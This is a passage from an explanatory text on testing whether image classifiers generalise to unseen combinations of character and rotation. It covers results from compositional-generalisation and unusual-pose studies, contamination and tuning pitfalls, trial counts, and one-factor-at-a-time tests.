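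In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) measured how many combinations of properties an ordinary network needs in training to generalise to the rest. They trained networks to name two properties of an image, such as a digit and its colour. When the training set had three digits and three colours, with each digit shown in only two of the colours, digit recognition was near 100% on familiar combinations and about 78% lower on the others.

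Adding images of the same combinations hardly helped. With four times as much data, accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. But this experiment paired each value with only one other value. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can't learn from more red 3s whether "3" refers to the shape or the colour.

Training on more varied combinations helped. Accuracy on unseen combinations was typically 60 to 80% when training covered between a quarter and three quarters of all combinations, and passed 90% on most datasets only above that range. For the first 20 characters in the grid, 90 of the 160 cells (56%) are in training. An ordinary network might therefore get many held-out cells wrong, though the familiar combinations are spread less evenly in the grid than in Uselis and colleagues' experiments.

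They also prove that far fewer combinations, two per value, are enough to generalise to all the others if a network's features are a sum of separate parts, one for each property. Suppose an upright pel has the features (2, 1), a pel turned by 90 degrees has (2, 4), and an upright tef has (5, 1). The turn adds (0, 3), so a turned tef should have (5, 4). The features of the pretrained networks CLIP and DINOv2 had this structure only in part. At least one of the tested networks exceeded 90% on some property in every dataset, but none did so on all properties.

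### People and networks on unusual poses

People are a useful comparison because they recognise most objects in poses they have rarely seen. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, made 147 images from 3D models of 51 everyday objects. The object was upright in 51 images and rotated in three dimensions in the other 96. Viewers chose between two names for each image, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

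| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

The choice of images put networks at a disadvantage. The researchers selected 45 of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had misidentified them, and they took the wrong answer options from its predictions. Even on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, the best of the five vision networks reached only 82% accuracy, while people were right almost every time.

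People who saw an image for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the vision networks, but they made different mistakes. To measure this, Ollikka and colleagues compared how often two viewers were both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time should agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of images by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's. For example, all the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it. Equal accuracy therefore did not mean that people and networks recognised objects in the same way.

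The multimodal models in this comparison are now old, and no one appears to have published a repeat with the leading models of late 2026. *RotBench* (2025) tests a related ability, telling which way up a photograph is. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised more than 70% of upside-down photographs as upside down, while Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised about half. A model could fail this test and still name the object correctly, or pass it and name the object incorrectly.

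*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that the performance of pretrained image networks typically falls as the viewpoint moves away from the reference views. This is consistent with blending, but performance could also fall because turning an object in three dimensions hides some of its parts. A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret when a character is rotated on a page, because the whole character stays visible.

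### Leaks, tuning and missing options

A held-out cell is useful only if the classifier has never seen it. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have scored high because its pretraining data was contaminated, since their 3D models were available online. A tester can check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on public characters and on newly invented ones of similar difficulty. If the model scores 96% on the public characters and 85% on the new ones, the public score is probably too high.

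Standard training can also fill the held-out cells unnoticed, because many training programs randomly rotate images or change their contrast. A character meant to appear only upright may then be shown at other angles. The tester should check these settings at each stage of training, including any pretraining.

Tuning on the test set can also inflate the measured accuracy. Suppose a researcher trains 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them on 400 images. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 92.8% on average, through luck alone. Trying several ranges of rotation and reporting the one that suits the method has the same effect. A safer procedure is to treat some fully seen characters as upright-only during development, choose all the settings on them, and use the real held-out cells once. Uselis and colleagues deliberately selected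 their models on the test set to give them the best possible chance. The models' failures are therefore more convincing, but a success under the same procedure would be weaker evidence.

Some tests make novel characters look easier to classify by leaving the old characters out of the options. A classifier might be right 90% of the time when choosing among five novel characters, but mistake half of their images for old characters when choosing among all 25. Its accuracy on the novel characters could then fall to 45%. A single average can also hide poor accuracy on novel characters. If accuracy is 90% on 20 old characters and 10% on five novel ones, the average is 74%, so the two groups need separate scores.

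### How many trials are enough

Lake and colleagues' one-shot classification task has 400 trials. At an error rate of 3%, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400), or about 0.85 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.7% to 5.2%, which is too wide to rank BPL, with 13 errors, against AttentiveMatcher, with 10. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true error rates of 3% and 4% requires about 5,300 separate trials for each classifier, though testing both on the same images can reduce this number.

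The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. In the Omniglot task they come in groups of 20 that share an alphabet and two writers, so one untidy writer can cause several errors. If the correlation within groups were 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 1.5 points.

The grid has the same problem. With ten test drawings per cell, its 105 held-out cells contain 1,050 images but only 15 different characters. If accuracy varies between characters with a standard deviation of 15 points, average accuracy has a standard error of 4.7 points for the ten upright-only characters and 6.7 for the five novel ones, even with unlimited drawings. This error shrinks with more characters but not with more rotations of the same drawings.

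### Changing one factor at a time

A network could score 93% in every held-out cell of the upright-only characters, with no leaks and plenty of trials, without having learned how rotation works. It might instead count loops, loose ends and forks, which stay the same when a character turns. The network's design doesn't show which method it uses either. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* explains that a network that passes information in one direction can interpolate between examples, but can also in principle approximate inference with a model of how images arise.

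Changing one factor at a time can separate these possibilities. Tef and pel have the same number of ends and forks and differ only in where the bar starts. A tester can take one drawing of tef and slide its bar up the stem without changing anything else. The network's answer should change to pel at a similar bar position for every rotation. A network that only counts parts would give the same answer wherever the bar starts.

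The tester can also rotate one drawing and keep the writer, stroke width and contrast the same. Any change in the classifier's answer must then come from the rotation. In a collection of real scans, tilted pages might come from a different scanner or from less careful writers, so a lower score on them could have several causes.

Predicting the result of a rotation is a more demanding test than giving a label. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open multimodal models on pictures of short strings that become other readable strings when turned upside down, as 91 becomes 16. Six of the models read both versions correctly at least 93% of the time. When they saw only the first version and had to predict the second, none of the nine was right more than 6.14% of the time. Models can therefore read a string before and after a transformation without being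 able to carry out the transformation. Because the upside-down strings were also made of ordinary upright characters, the experiment does not test whether the models can read inverted letters.

Changing values inside the network can test whether it uses a separate record of the angle. If researchers find internal values that seem to store the angle, they can copy them from the network's record of a pel turned by 90 degrees into its record of an upright tef. If the values represent only rotation, the result should resemble the record of a tef turned by 90 degrees, and the network should still label it tef. Success with characters the network has seen only upright would be much stronger evidence than accuracy, especially if random changes of the same size had no such effect.

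Finding a suitable internal record does not show that the network uses it. In one of Wang and colleagues' models, the internal state during prediction moved towards the state the model had when reading the rotated string, but the output still favoured the original string.

All these tests rotate the characters with a program, but people who turn the page while writing may also change the slant or the order of their strokes. A claim about real documents therefore needs a further test, in which the same people write both old and new characters on pages turned to known angles.
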